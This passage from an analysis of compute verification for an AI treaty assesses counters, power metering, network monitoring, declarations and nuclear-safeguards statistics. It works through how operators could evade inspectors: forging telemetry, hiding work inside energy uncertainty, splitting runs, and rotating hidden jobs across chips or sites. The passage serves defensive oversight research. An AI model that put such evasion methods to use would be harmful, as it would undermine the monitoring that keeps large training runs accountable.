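A chip's own counters are the most direct evidence of how much arithmetic it did, but the verifier has to choose the right one. The "GPU utilization" figure in Nvidia's standard tools measures the share of time in which the chip was running any program. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory can therefore show 100 per cent while doing very little arithmetic.

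A larger problem is that the operator's own software reads the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that an operator could invent the readings, or replay a recording from a permitted job while running a different one. Preventing this would require a protected path from the counter to the verifier and a way to prove that the software is unaltered. Kimpson and colleagues say that such protections don't yet exist. Until they do, the readings could be wrong by any amount, and an operator could forge them for 100,000 chips as easily as for one.

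The main test that Gargiulo and Kulp describe, by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, used counter readings to recognise training rather than to calculate FLOP. The detector averaged 98.2 per cent accuracy across twenty families of disguise, none of which it had seen before, but 42.6 per cent in the hardest case. The readings were genuine, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an operator forged them.

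*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a way to avoid relying on the operator's readings. The verifier gives the chip tasks, such as matrix multiplications or calculations that have to use data in the chip's own memory, and measures how the chip performs. The results correlate with how busy the chip is but don't provide a count of its operations.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an earlier method that uses signed logs. A chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the operator would keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then take the logs from a random sample of chips and re-run parts of the training to confirm that the record leads to the saved weights. If it does, they can use the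 record to calculate the run's FLOP fairly accurately. The method depends on matching every snapshot to a job, because the snapshots contain no count of operations. Shavit presented it as a design with open problems, and noted that many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features.

### Electricity metering

Every operation costs energy, and a verifier can put a meter on a power cable without trusting anything inside the chip. The relation between the two is:

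energy used = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

The overhead is the energy the chip uses regardless of how much arithmetic it does. To calculate the number of operations, the verifier has to know both the overhead and the energy per operation, and the operator can influence both.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation on an A100. With 16-bit numbers, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because some numbers make more transistors switch than others. If a meter shows that arithmetic used 200 joules, the chip could have performed from about 90 to 180 trillion of these operations. Across all the number formats they tested, from 8-bit integers to 32-bit numbers, the energy per operation varied 25-fold.

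An operator could exploit this uncertainty by doing its declared work cheaply and spending the saved energy on something else. Kimpson and colleagues derived a limit on how much it could hide:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × spread in their energy cost + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

Suppose the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers and took up 42 per cent of an A100's capacity. The energy per declared operation can vary by 1.09 picojoules, and a hidden operation uses at least 0.51 picojoules. This variation could therefore conceal hidden work equal to 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51, or 0.90 of the chip's 16-bit capacity. An uncertainty of 41 watts in the overhead adds another 0.26, for a total of 1.16. Hidden work also has to fit in the 58 per cent of the time that the declared work leaves free, but 8-bit operations can run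 at twice the 16-bit rate, so this limit is also 1.16. In the worst case, the verifier can't use the meter to rule out that the chip performed more hidden operations than it could have performed in the whole period at its 16-bit rate.

Some combinations of the assumptions behind that limit may be impossible in practice. The researchers tested how much work an operator could hide by running pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work added. They hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true limit for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16.

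The hidden operations that use the least energy are multiplications by zero, which don't train anything. The researchers also measured layers of a real language model running mostly on 8-bit numbers, where an operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. Putting that figure into their formula and leaving the other assumptions unchanged lowers the limit from 1.16 to about 0.4, but this reduction isn't enough to make the method work.

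Kimpson and colleagues lower the limit to 0.059 only by adding several more conditions. The verifier has to re-run the declared work to learn how much energy it uses, know the chip's clock speed and where its data were stored, and assume that hidden work uses at least as much energy as those model layers. No method of observing the clock speed is ready to use, and without it re-running barely improves on the worst case. They tested single chips and give no limit for a whole facility. If the same fractions applied to the invented facility, 0.059 of its monthly capacity would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so even under the most favourable conditions a power meter alone would not rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP.

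Measurements of four A100s of the same model agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent, so a verifier can reasonably apply a measurement from one chip to others of its type. But if that measurement is wrong, it will be wrong in the same direction for nearly all of them. Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from a counter inside the chip, and assumed it was accurate to 5 per cent because Nvidia publishes no figure for the A100. A meter on a building's electricity supply would have its own error and would also record the energy used for cooling.

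### What a power reading can show

Power draw is better evidence of whether a chip was active than of how many operations it performed. A chip that drew no power for a month did no computing. If it did draw power, estimating the number of operations requires knowing the energy per operation, which depends on number format and clock speed.

This makes it harder to verify that a chip is idle than that it is switched off. The idle A100s drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what they had been doing before. Allowing for the meter's error, the uncertainty is the 41 watts used above. At 2.53 picojoules per operation, 41 watts could power hidden work equal to about 5 per cent of a chip's 16-bit capacity. On the same assumptions, 100,000 apparently idle chips in the invented facility could perform 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a month. A treaty that relies on chips being inactive should therefore require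 owners to switch them off.

The way a chip's power use varies over time can also show what kind of work it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp put a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering seventeen AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. They then disguised training in four ways and tested a detector on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

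Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a different approach on one H200. He recorded permitted work and flagged anything that departed from it, so the detector didn't need examples of cheating. Over a test day, it caught all 188 stretches of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A single alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but if that rate held across 100,000 chips, inspectors would face about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. With one badly chosen set, the detector missed all 188 stretches and gave no sign that anything was wrong. If a verifier used the same recordings for a whole facility, a bad set would affect every chip.

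Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that uses a single power meter for a whole facility. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power rises and falls about once a second. The detector follows this rhythm even when it drifts. From five minutes of readings, it caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a day the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small training experiments, this disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model.

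That penalty would help a verifier, because a developer who had to double or triple its compute would need more chips and have more chip-hours to account for. However, all the power data came from a simulation, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector. Even with real data, the rhythm would at most reveal how many training steps the chips completed, so the verifier would still need to know how much computation each step involved.

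### Network monitoring

A verifier could measure a training job more directly by monitoring the data that chips send one another. In ordinary training, the verifier can work out the number of steps from the number of exchanges, then multiply by the FLOP in each step to get the total. But this works only if the verifier knows how the developer is training. With the low-communication methods described earlier, sites might exchange updates only once every 500 steps, and a verifier who assumed one exchange per step would underestimate the computation by a factor of 500.

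Baker and colleagues therefore propose that devices on the network cables record random samples of the traffic, including the small programs that tell the chips what to calculate. Recording everything isn't practical, since a busy connection could fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds. The verifier would re-run some of the recorded programs on trusted chips and check that the rest of the traffic fits the declared job. But Baker and colleagues say no one yet knows how to establish from the recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program, so there is no error rate that a treaty could rely on.

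*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would timestamp the traffic in and out of a data centre and compute a hash of it, a short code that changes if the data change. If the verifier later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared jobs would have produced exactly that traffic. The verifier could then check the declaration against this evidence, but would still have to calculate the FLOP from the declared jobs.

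A flaw in the design of network monitoring devices would affect every chip they cover. Errors from random sampling are independent, because whether the verifier records one exchange doesn't affect whether it records the next.

### Operator declarations and the EU's 30 per cent margin

Most of these methods eventually depend on the operator declaring what it ran. The European Commission gives two ways of converting such a declaration into FLOP. The first multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak rate and their average utilisation. In one of its examples, a developer used 200,000 chip-hours on A100s:

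200,000 × 3,600 seconds × 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 10^23 FLOP

The 0.5 in this calculation is the assumed utilisation of 50 per cent. The second method needs no utilisation figure because it counts six FLOP per weight for each training token, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens. If a developer can do both calculations for the same run, a large difference between the results would be a reason to look more closely.

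The Commission accepts any method if the result is, in the developer's "best judgement", accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. It says it allows this margin because precise estimates are difficult, especially before training has finished. Developers also have to document their assumptions and the uncertainty. With this margin, the true utilisation in the first example could be anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent.

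This 30 per cent margin is already wide enough to matter near a legal threshold. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. For a single declared run, treaty drafters could address this by requiring close review of any report above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, since 30 per cent more than that is 10^25.

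Treaty verifiers couldn't use the Commission's 30 per cent margin for total compute. At 40 per cent utilisation, the invented facility performs about 10^26 FLOP a month, so a 30 per cent error could hide three training runs of 10^25 FLOP there and about 155 across the whole country. In a country of this size, a treaty's tolerance would be only about 0.2 per cent. The two margins serve different purposes, since the Commission wants to know roughly how large a model's training was and asks a company that it can investigate, while a treaty verifier would be looking for work that a state had deliberately left out.

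A company's estimation method can also introduce the same error into all its declarations. If it assumes 50 per cent utilisation for all its jobs but achieves 45, every declaration will be too high by about a tenth. A dishonest operator may want to declare too little if the treaty limits compute used, or too much if inspectors are comparing declared work with the hours that the chips were running, because fictitious jobs can account for time spent on a prohibited one. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicate jobs and for code that includes unnecessary calculations.

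### Re-running a sample of declared work

A verifier can check a declaration by repeating part of the work. For a training run, the operator hands over saved versions of the model and the data used between them. The verifier picks a stretch between two saved versions at random, repeats the training from the earlier version and checks that it leads to the later one. For inference, the verifier repeats a random sample of requests. Software can count the operations as the sample runs, and the verifier scales the count up to the whole job.

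The count for the sample should be close to exact. Deciding whether two results match is harder, because the same program can give slightly different answers on different chips, or even on the same chip. The order in which a chip adds numbers affects how it rounds them. Baker and colleagues argue that a verifier can make inference exactly repeatable by using whole-number arithmetic, fixing the random choices, and processing requests in the same groups as the operator did. In some training experiments, the variation between honest runs was small compared with the signs of cheating. A useful safeguard in ordinary training is to put the data in a random order that the operator can't choose. Reinforcement learning is harder to protect because the model produces the data during training.

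As of mid-2025, Baker and colleagues knew of only limited experimental tests of these safeguards. Re-running jobs also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the operator's models and data, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to achieve. If the verifier's chips differ from the operator's, the resulting error may affect every job the verifier repeats.

### Accounting for the idle time

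Re-running can confirm that declared work is genuine, but it can't show that the operator did nothing else. If inspectors confirm all 10^26 FLOP that the invented facility declares for a month, they have established only a minimum for its compute use. The facility still has 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP of capacity to account for, so the operator also has to show that its chips were idle the rest of the time.

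A verifier can do this in chip-hours, much as inspectors draw up a chip balance:

unexplained = chip-hours available − chip-hours of confirmed work − chip-hours shown to be idle

If inspectors confirm 50 million of the facility's 72 million monthly chip-hours as declared work, and show from power readings that chips were off for another 20 million, two million remain unaccounted for. That is too few for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, but far more than the facility's share of the national tolerance, which is about 137,000.

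Utilisation causes trouble here as well, because inspectors have to convert the declared FLOP into chip-hours. Baker and colleagues describe one method:

chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose all the chips were on throughout the month and the operator declared 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors assume 40 per cent utilisation, the declared work accounts for all 72 million chip-hours. But if the operator actually reached 50 per cent, that work needed only 57.6 million chip-hours. The other 14.4 million would have been enough, at the same utilisation, for 2.6 × 10^25 undeclared FLOP.

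Inspectors could protect themselves by assuming 50 per cent utilisation, but an honest operator who reached only 40 per cent would then appear to be missing 14.4 million hours. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the highest realistic utilisation for that kind of work, and helping operators to reach it. This would reduce unfair accusations, although a state might hesitate to help a rival run its chips more efficiently.

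### One run or many jobs

Even if inspectors measured the facility's total compute perfectly, they wouldn't know what the operator had used it for. A monthly total of 10^26 FLOP could be a single training run, ten thousand small jobs of 10^22 FLOP each, or a month of answering customers' questions. The difference doesn't matter under a treaty that limits total use, but if the treaty limits each run to 10^25 FLOP, the single run would be a serious violation and the other two uses would be legal.

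To enforce a limit on each run, inspectors therefore have to attribute the computation to particular models. They can't assume that the operator's division into jobs is correct. A developer could declare a run of 10^25 FLOP as ten separate runs of 10^24, each starting from the model the previous one produced. Each declaration would describe its job accurately, and re-running a sample of the job would confirm it. Inspectors would have to trace each model's starting weights back to their origin to discover that the ten jobs were a single run. Shavit's snapshots could help, because chips that store parts of the same model at the same time are probably working on the same run, even if they are in different buildings.

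A verifier could instead try to make large training runs impossible. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data entering and leaving a group of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the outside, enough to send answers to customers but not to exchange training updates. The verifier wouldn't need to see any code. But the limit would have to take into account training methods that need less communication. A developer who sends updates every 500 steps, compressed to a quarter of their size, needs 2,000 times less traffic, so a limit designed for ordinary training might not prevent the run.

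Recognising training from power or counter readings helps with attribution, but it doesn't identify the model being trained. Reinforcement learning also makes the distinction between training and inference less helpful. When a model generates thousands of attempts at a task, its chips are doing inference, but the developer uses the results to train it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer has to count the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, including samples it later discards. A detector might correctly label this work as inference, and a verifier who relied on that label would leave it out of the training run's total.

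The Commission's rules also let developers leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and exploratory research that only adds to their staff's knowledge, so accurate figures for every model wouldn't necessarily add up to a facility's total. The omitted work still uses chips and would show up on a power meter. A treaty verifier who added up the reported training runs would have to account separately for this work, and for everything the facility did for customers, before treating any remaining compute as suspicious.

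## How errors add up in facility and national totals

Before inspectors treat unexplained compute as suspicious, they need to know how much of it could be measurement error. They might estimate each chip's work for the month, then add up 100,000 estimates for one facility or five million for the invented country. Some errors almost disappear in such a sum, while others grow in proportion to the total.

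The examples below measure work in chip-equivalents. One chip-equivalent is the work an H100 does in a 30-day month at 40 per cent utilisation. A hypothetical facility running at that utilisation does 100,000 chip-equivalents of work a month, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 9,600.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The International Atomic Energy Agency explains the difference between random and systematic error in a statistical manual for its inspectors, IAEA (1982), using the example of a laboratory that measures the share of uranium in six fuel pellets. Random error differs from pellet to pellet, so one reading may be slightly high and the next slightly low. Systematic error is the same for all six, perhaps because the method always reads high. Extra readings average out the random error but do not reduce the systematic error.

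The reading for one chip may be 8 per cent too high and its neighbour's 5 per cent too low, but over 100,000 chips these errors largely cancel in the total. If inspectors use the wrong figure for the energy per operation, however, they will misjudge every chip in the same direction, and those errors will not cancel.

Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty*, give the formula that nuclear inspectors use. Inspectors measure *n* of a site's *N* items, average the differences between their readings and the operator's, and scale the average up to all *N*:

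variance of the total = *N*² × (random variance ÷ *n* + systematic variance)

The standard deviation describes the typical size of an error, and the variance is the standard deviation squared. Averaging *n* readings divides the variance of the random error by *n* but does not change an error that all the readings share. Scaling the result up from one item to *N* items multiplies the standard deviation by *N* and the variance by *N*².

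Suppose inspectors measure all 100,000 chips in a facility, with a random error of 10 per cent per chip and a systematic error of 2 per cent. Burr and colleagues use these values in an example. Nobody has shown that a method of measuring compute achieves them, and 2 per cent is probably optimistic. The two parts of the standard deviation are:

random part = 100,000 × 0.10 ÷ √100,000 ≈ 32 chip-equivalents

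systematic part = 100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000 chip-equivalents

Their combined figure is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is still almost exactly 2,000. The table shows the same calculation for smaller samples.

| Chips measured | Random part | Systematic part | Combined standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,236 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 2,000 | 2,025 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,002 |
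| 100,000 | 32 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Measuring a thousand times as many chips reduces the combined error by only about a tenth. The table covers only measurement error, and a small sample could also miss the chips doing hidden work. Uneven workloads also make little difference to the combined error. If the work per chip varies by half its average, the random part for all 100,000 chips rises from 32 to 35, using the version of the formula for proportional errors.

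Nuclear plants have the same problem. In the IAEA manual's example of a fuel factory that takes in 240 tonnes of uranium, the material balance has a standard deviation of 212 kg, and systematic errors make up 92 per cent of the variance. *The Use of Repeated Measurement for Decreasing the Number of False Alarms* (Goldman, Stirpe and Smith, 1982) suggests repeating measurements when technology can't make individual measurements more precise. In the invented facility, repetition would reduce the random error of 32 but not the systematic error of 2,000.

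### The 3.3 rule

To test the operator's declaration, inspectors subtract the declared total from their own and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. For an honest operator, the difference varies around zero. If the errors are normally distributed, it exceeds 1.645 standard deviations 5 per cent of the time, so a threshold set there gives a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

A violation moves the centre of the curve up by the amount of hidden work. For 95 per cent of the curve to lie above the threshold, its centre has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher. The violation must therefore be at least 3.29 standard deviations in size, which gives the rule:

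largest acceptable standard deviation = smallest violation to be caught ÷ 3.3

The limit on the standard deviation is 2.4 kg for 8 kg of plutonium, the example that Burr and colleagues use. For a run of 9,600 chip-equivalents, the limit is about 2,900, so the facility passes because its standard deviation is 2,000. Inspectors would raise an alarm at an excess of about 3,300 and would catch the run 99.9 per cent of the time. The smallest violation they could catch 95 per cent of the time is 6,600 chip-equivalents.

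The facility would narrowly fail if the systematic error were 3 per cent instead of 2. Inspectors therefore need a good estimate of that error, which they have to get by comparing separate calibrations or inspection periods. Measuring more chips with the same calibration wouldn't help, because every reading would contain the same error.

Burr and colleagues simulated how well this works. They estimated the errors from earlier inspection data, then calculated how many items inspectors would have to measure to satisfy the 3.3 rule. The correct number was 22. With data from two periods and two items in each, the result was typically off by about 13. With five periods and 100 items in each, it was still typically off by about 6, and the researchers considered that much data unrealistic.

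### From one facility to the country

If all fifty facilities share the 2 per cent error, the national total of five million chip-equivalents has a standard deviation of 100,000. The random part is only 224. The smallest violation is still 9,600, so the limit stays at 2,900, which is now about 0.06 per cent of the total.

That requirement is hard to meet. The IAEA's international standard for uranium fuel factories, which it considers achievable in practice, is a standard deviation of 0.3 per cent. The factory in the manual's example achieves 0.09 per cent of its input, which is still above the required 0.06 per cent.

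Accounting is difficult at large plutonium plants for the same reason. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits Miller's argument that accounting can't meet the IAEA's detection goals at plants with high throughput. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the limit of 2.4 kg is 0.03 per cent of the throughput.

The national total is less uncertain if each facility has its own calibration and the errors are independent. In the IAEA manual's example of this case, three pellets go to one laboratory and three to another. Each laboratory's error affects all three of its pellets, so more readings there won't remove it, but the two laboratories' errors may partly cancel. Similarly, an error that is systematic within a facility can behave like a random one in the national total. If the errors are shared, inspectors add the fifty standard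 deviations of 2,000 and get 100,000. If the errors are independent, inspectors take the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations, which gives about 14,000.

| Total tested | Standard deviation | Limit under the 3.3 rule | Chance of detecting a 9,600 violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One facility | 2,000 | 2,900 | 99.9% |
| Country, shared error | 100,000 | 2,900 | 6% |
| Country, independent errors | 14,000 | 2,900 | 17% |

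With a shared error, the chance of an alarm is 5 per cent when the country is honest and only 6 per cent when it is hiding a run, so the test is almost worthless. Independent errors help, but the country still fails by a factor of about five. Real errors would probably be a mixture of the two, and a shared error of only half a percentage point would by itself contribute 25,000 to the national standard deviation.

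A national total that agrees with the declaration is therefore weak evidence of compliance. If the errors are independent and inspectors find no difference, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hidden work still reaches 28,000 chip-equivalents, enough for almost three runs. In an IAEA example, the corresponding interval for missing plutonium extends from below zero to 10.6 kg. It includes both no loss and the 8 kg that inspectors are looking for, so the measurement can't rule out either.

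### Six hundred tests a year

Since single facilities pass, inspectors could test each one every month instead of using a national total, which would mean 600 tests a year. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each test, they can expect 30 false alarms a year from a country that has kept every rule. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given month is 92 per cent.

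Inspectors can reduce the number by raising the threshold. Nuclear accounting systems usually raise an alarm at two to three standard deviations, according to *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015). The table shows what different thresholds would mean for the invented country.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms a year from 600 tests | Chance of detecting 9,600 at one facility |
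|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 30 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 14 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 96% |
| 3.76 | 0.05 | 85% |

Three standard deviations looks like a good threshold, with about one false alarm a year and little loss of detection. But the divisor in the 3.3 rule depends on the threshold, so it rises to 3 + 1.645, or about 4.6. This lowers the largest acceptable standard deviation from 2,900 to about 2,100, a limit the facility only just meets.

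The false alarms may also cluster. A calibration error can last for months, so the 30 alarms might come from two or three facilities that each raise one every month. If all fifty facilities shared the error, most months would have few or no alarms, and then nearly every facility would raise one at once. An inspectorate that saw this should check its own instruments before accusing anyone.

The IAEA manual says inspectors who run many tests should expect a few alarms by chance and not be unduly concerned. It tells them to rely on a small set of principal tests, whose false-alarm rate they control, and to use the other tests to check assumptions and find causes. Even a difference too large for measurement error to explain may come from faulty records, as in the chip balance.

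### A violation spread over fifty sites

A violator who knows that inspectors test each facility could divide the run among all fifty. Each would do 192 chip-equivalents of hidden work, about a tenth of a standard deviation. With the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, this raises the chance of an alarm at each facility from 5 to 6 per cent. Inspectors who expected two or three false alarms a month would see three on average, so they would have no reason to suspect anything. All fifty facilities can pass the 3.3 rule while the country hides a complete run.

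The next table compares fifty facility tests with one test of the national total. In both cases the errors are independent and the thresholds give an honest country a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm in the month. The threshold for each facility test is 3.08 standard deviations.

| Violation | Fifty facility tests | One national test |
|---|---|---|
| 9,600 at one facility | 96% | 17% |
| 192 at each of fifty facilities | 7% | 17% |

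Facility tests are far better than a test of the national total at detecting a careless violator, but worse at detecting a careful one. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, analysed the same choice for a loss spread over time, assuming that the diverter would choose whatever pattern was hardest to detect. Under that assumption, a single test of the overall balance gives the highest detection probability that inspectors can guarantee. The IAEA manual applies this result to space as well, so testing each site separately lowers the guaranteed probability. However, inspectors would then know where to look after an alarm, which they would not know from a national total.

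In the invented country, the guaranteed probability is only 17 per cent, so choosing the best test isn't enough. The violator would find it hard to train one model across fifty sites, but it could break a cap on total use by running separate jobs at those sites.

### Calibrating in smaller groups

If errors are independent, each facility's systematic error would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent for the national total to pass the 3.3 rule. Inspectors could try to build better instruments, or they could keep a 2 per cent error in each calibration but calibrate smaller groups of chips separately, so that more of the errors cancelled. The second option would take about 1,200 independent calibrations, or 24 per facility, each covering about 4,200 chips.

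Calibrations are hard to make independent. If all 1,200 groups relied on the same wrong figure for the energy per operation, they would share that error however many technicians had visited. Calibrations also go out of date. The IAEA manual notes that laboratory conditions change from day to day or week to week, so a correction may apply only to the period when somebody measured it. Calibrating the groups independently adds no tests, and so no false alarms, provided inspectors estimate the remaining error correctly. But it takes time and staff to complete 1,200 calibrations before the first reliable total, and to repeat them afterwards.

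A shared calibration is better for some purposes. Burr and colleagues point out that a loss from a storage tank at rest is easier to detect than one during a transfer between tanks. Two readings from the same tank contain the same systematic error, which cancels when inspectors subtract one from the other. If all fifty facilities had exactly the same calibration error, inspectors could compare the facilities. A run at a single site would stand out clearly, because that site's measured work would exceed its declaration by 9.6 percentage points more than at the other sites. But 192 extra chip-equivalents at every site would look exactly like a calibration that reads 0.19 per cent too high. Inspectors could also compare one month with the next, which would reveal a new run but not one that had been going since the first reading.

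### Closing balances more often

Frequent balances help detect a violator who acts quickly. The facility performs 1.2 million chip-equivalents in a year. If the same 2 per cent error persists all year, the yearly total has a standard deviation of 24,000, and a test of that total has only an 11 per cent chance of detecting a month-long run of 9,600. A test of that month's total would almost certainly detect it.

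A violator can evade the monthly tests by doing 800 chip-equivalents of hidden work each month for a year. Each monthly test has an 11 per cent chance of raising an alarm. A test of the yearly total has the same chance if the calibration error never changes, but a 40 per cent chance if inspectors recalibrate every month and the errors are independent.

Twelve tests a year also give an honest facility more chances to fail. If errors are independent and each test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 per cent with twelve tests, compared with 5 per cent with one.

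Frequent measurements may also be less complete. Burr and colleagues report that nuclear plants that calculate material balances daily rely on shortcuts. At the THORP reprocessing plant in England, operators could read the volume in a tank every few seconds but measured plutonium concentration less than once a week. For roughly daily balances, they inferred the concentration from the liquid's density. A compute inspectorate that wanted daily totals might similarly rely on power readings and re-run declared jobs later.

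Burr and colleagues also consider collecting data frequently but deciding only once a year whether to raise an alarm. This avoids the monthly false alarms, but an alarm about a January run would come eleven months late.

### Keeping a running total

Inspectors can instead add each month's discrepancy to those of earlier months and test the running total. Avenhaus and colleagues study this method and a variant called CUSUM (cumulative sum). In its usual form, CUSUM subtracts a small allowance from each new discrepancy and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. The reset prevents a long honest period from building up a surplus that hides a later violation.

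Running totals work well when errors reverse from one period to the next, as the timing gaps in a chip balance do. For compute used, how well they work depends on calibration. Suppose a facility does 800 chip-equivalents of hidden work every month and its monthly errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 2,000 (2 per cent). After *k* months the hidden work adds up to 800*k*, while the standard deviation grows only to 2,000√*k*. The hidden work reaches 3.3 standard deviations after 68 months, by which time the violator has done more than five runs. If better calibration reduced the monthly error to 0.4 per cent, three months would be enough. If the same 2 per cent error persisted every month, the total error would grow as fast as the hidden work, and waiting would not help.

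Each monthly test of the running total creates another chance of a false alarm. In *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, Avenhaus and colleagues distinguish tests that decide on fixed dates from tests that decide, as data arrive, whether to raise an alarm or continue. They show that most tests of the second kind will eventually raise a false alarm if they continue indefinitely, so they suggest judging them by the average time until the first false alarm and the average time to detect a real loss. Raising the alarm threshold lengthens both times. In their simulations of a large reprocessing plant, no test was best in all circumstances, and they advise against running every test at once because inspectors would lose control of the false-alarm rate.

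### Checking individual chips as well as the total

A total can hide a large discrepancy in a few chips. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with nuclear material, so they also compare the operator's figure for each item with their own. Burr and colleagues simulated an inspection of 30 items from a population of 200. When the operator had falsified 20 of the 200, the item-by-item tests and the test of the total each had a 17 per cent chance of detecting it. With 40 falsified, the chance was 6 per cent for the item tests and 14 per cent for the total. These chances are low because the simulation assumed large measurement errors, but the example shows why inspectors use both methods. Item tests are suited to finding a few large discrepancies, while a test of the total is suited to finding many small ones.

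In the invented country, item tests could expose a violation that the facility totals miss. Suppose each site declares 192 chips idle but runs them all month. Each chip's use would exceed its declaration by a full chip-equivalent, almost ten times the standard deviation for one chip. A threshold of three standard deviations would catch essentially all of these chips but also produce about 135 false alarms per facility each month, or almost 7,000 nationally. A threshold of five would still catch nearly all of them, with one or two false alarms a month across the country. These estimates assume that errors follow a normal distribution even that far from the average, and real errors often don't.

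The operator could respond by moving the hidden job to a different set of 192 chips at each site every 83 minutes. Over the month, every chip would do 83 minutes of hidden work, an excess of only 0.19 per cent, and neither the item tests nor the facility totals would reveal the job. Inspectors could counter this by reading each chip every hour instead of every month, because a chip that had worked through an hour when it was supposed to be idle would stand out. But that would require 720 times as many tests, and a threshold of five standard deviations would then give about 1,000 false alarms a month, even if hourly readings were as accurate as monthly ones.

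## How many chips to inspect

Testing every chip every hour would raise more alarms than inspectors could investigate. They can instead pick a small number of chips at random and examine each one thoroughly. The number they need depends mainly on how many chips a violation would involve.

Burr and colleagues describe the International Atomic Energy Agency's traditional method for nuclear inspections, zero-defect sampling, in which a sample passes only if inspectors find no defects in it. In a compute treaty, a defect could be a chip that is missing from its declared site, is a different type from the one declared, or took part in a prohibited training run. Before drawing the sample, inspectors decide how high a chance they will accept of missing every violating chip. If they accept a 10 per cent chance, the detection probability is 90 per cent.

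### The sample-size formula

Suppose the register lists *N* chips, *r* of them break the rule, and inspectors pick *n* at random. The chance that the first violating chip escapes the sample is (*N* − *n*) ÷ *N*, or 1 − *n*/*N*. If it does, the chance that the second also escapes is (*N* − *n* − 1) ÷ (*N* − 1), which is almost the same. Multiplying *r* such factors gives the chance of missing them all:

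chance of missing all ≈ (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*

Setting this equal to *b*, the accepted chance, and solving for *n* gives the sample size:

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*r*))

Each factor after the first is slightly smaller than 1 − *n*/*N*, so the formula slightly overestimates how many inspections are necessary. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the excess is at most three items in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards.

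The IAEA manual applies the formula to a fuel factory with 12,000 items, each containing 20 kg of uranium. Someone would have to empty 75 of them to obtain 1,500 kg. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one empty item, inspectors need to check 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/75)), or 470 items.

### One chip or 9,600

In the invented country, *N* is five million. The table shows how many chips inspectors have to examine for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one violating chip.

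| Violating chips | Example | Inspections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One misplaced chip | 4,500,000 |
| 100 | A small smuggled shipment | 114,000 |
| 960 | 10^24 FLOP in 30 days | 12,000 |
| 9,600 | 10^25 FLOP in 30 days | 1,200 |
| 96,000 | 10^26 FLOP in 30 days | 120 |

To have a 90 per cent chance of picking one particular chip, inspectors have to examine 90 per cent of all the chips. If there are 9,600 violating chips and inspectors need to find only one of them, 1,200 inspections give the same chance. Inspectors need to examine a share of about 2.3 ÷ *r* of the stock, whatever its size, where *r* is the number of violating chips and is not very small. For 9,600 violating chips, that share is about one chip in 4,200.

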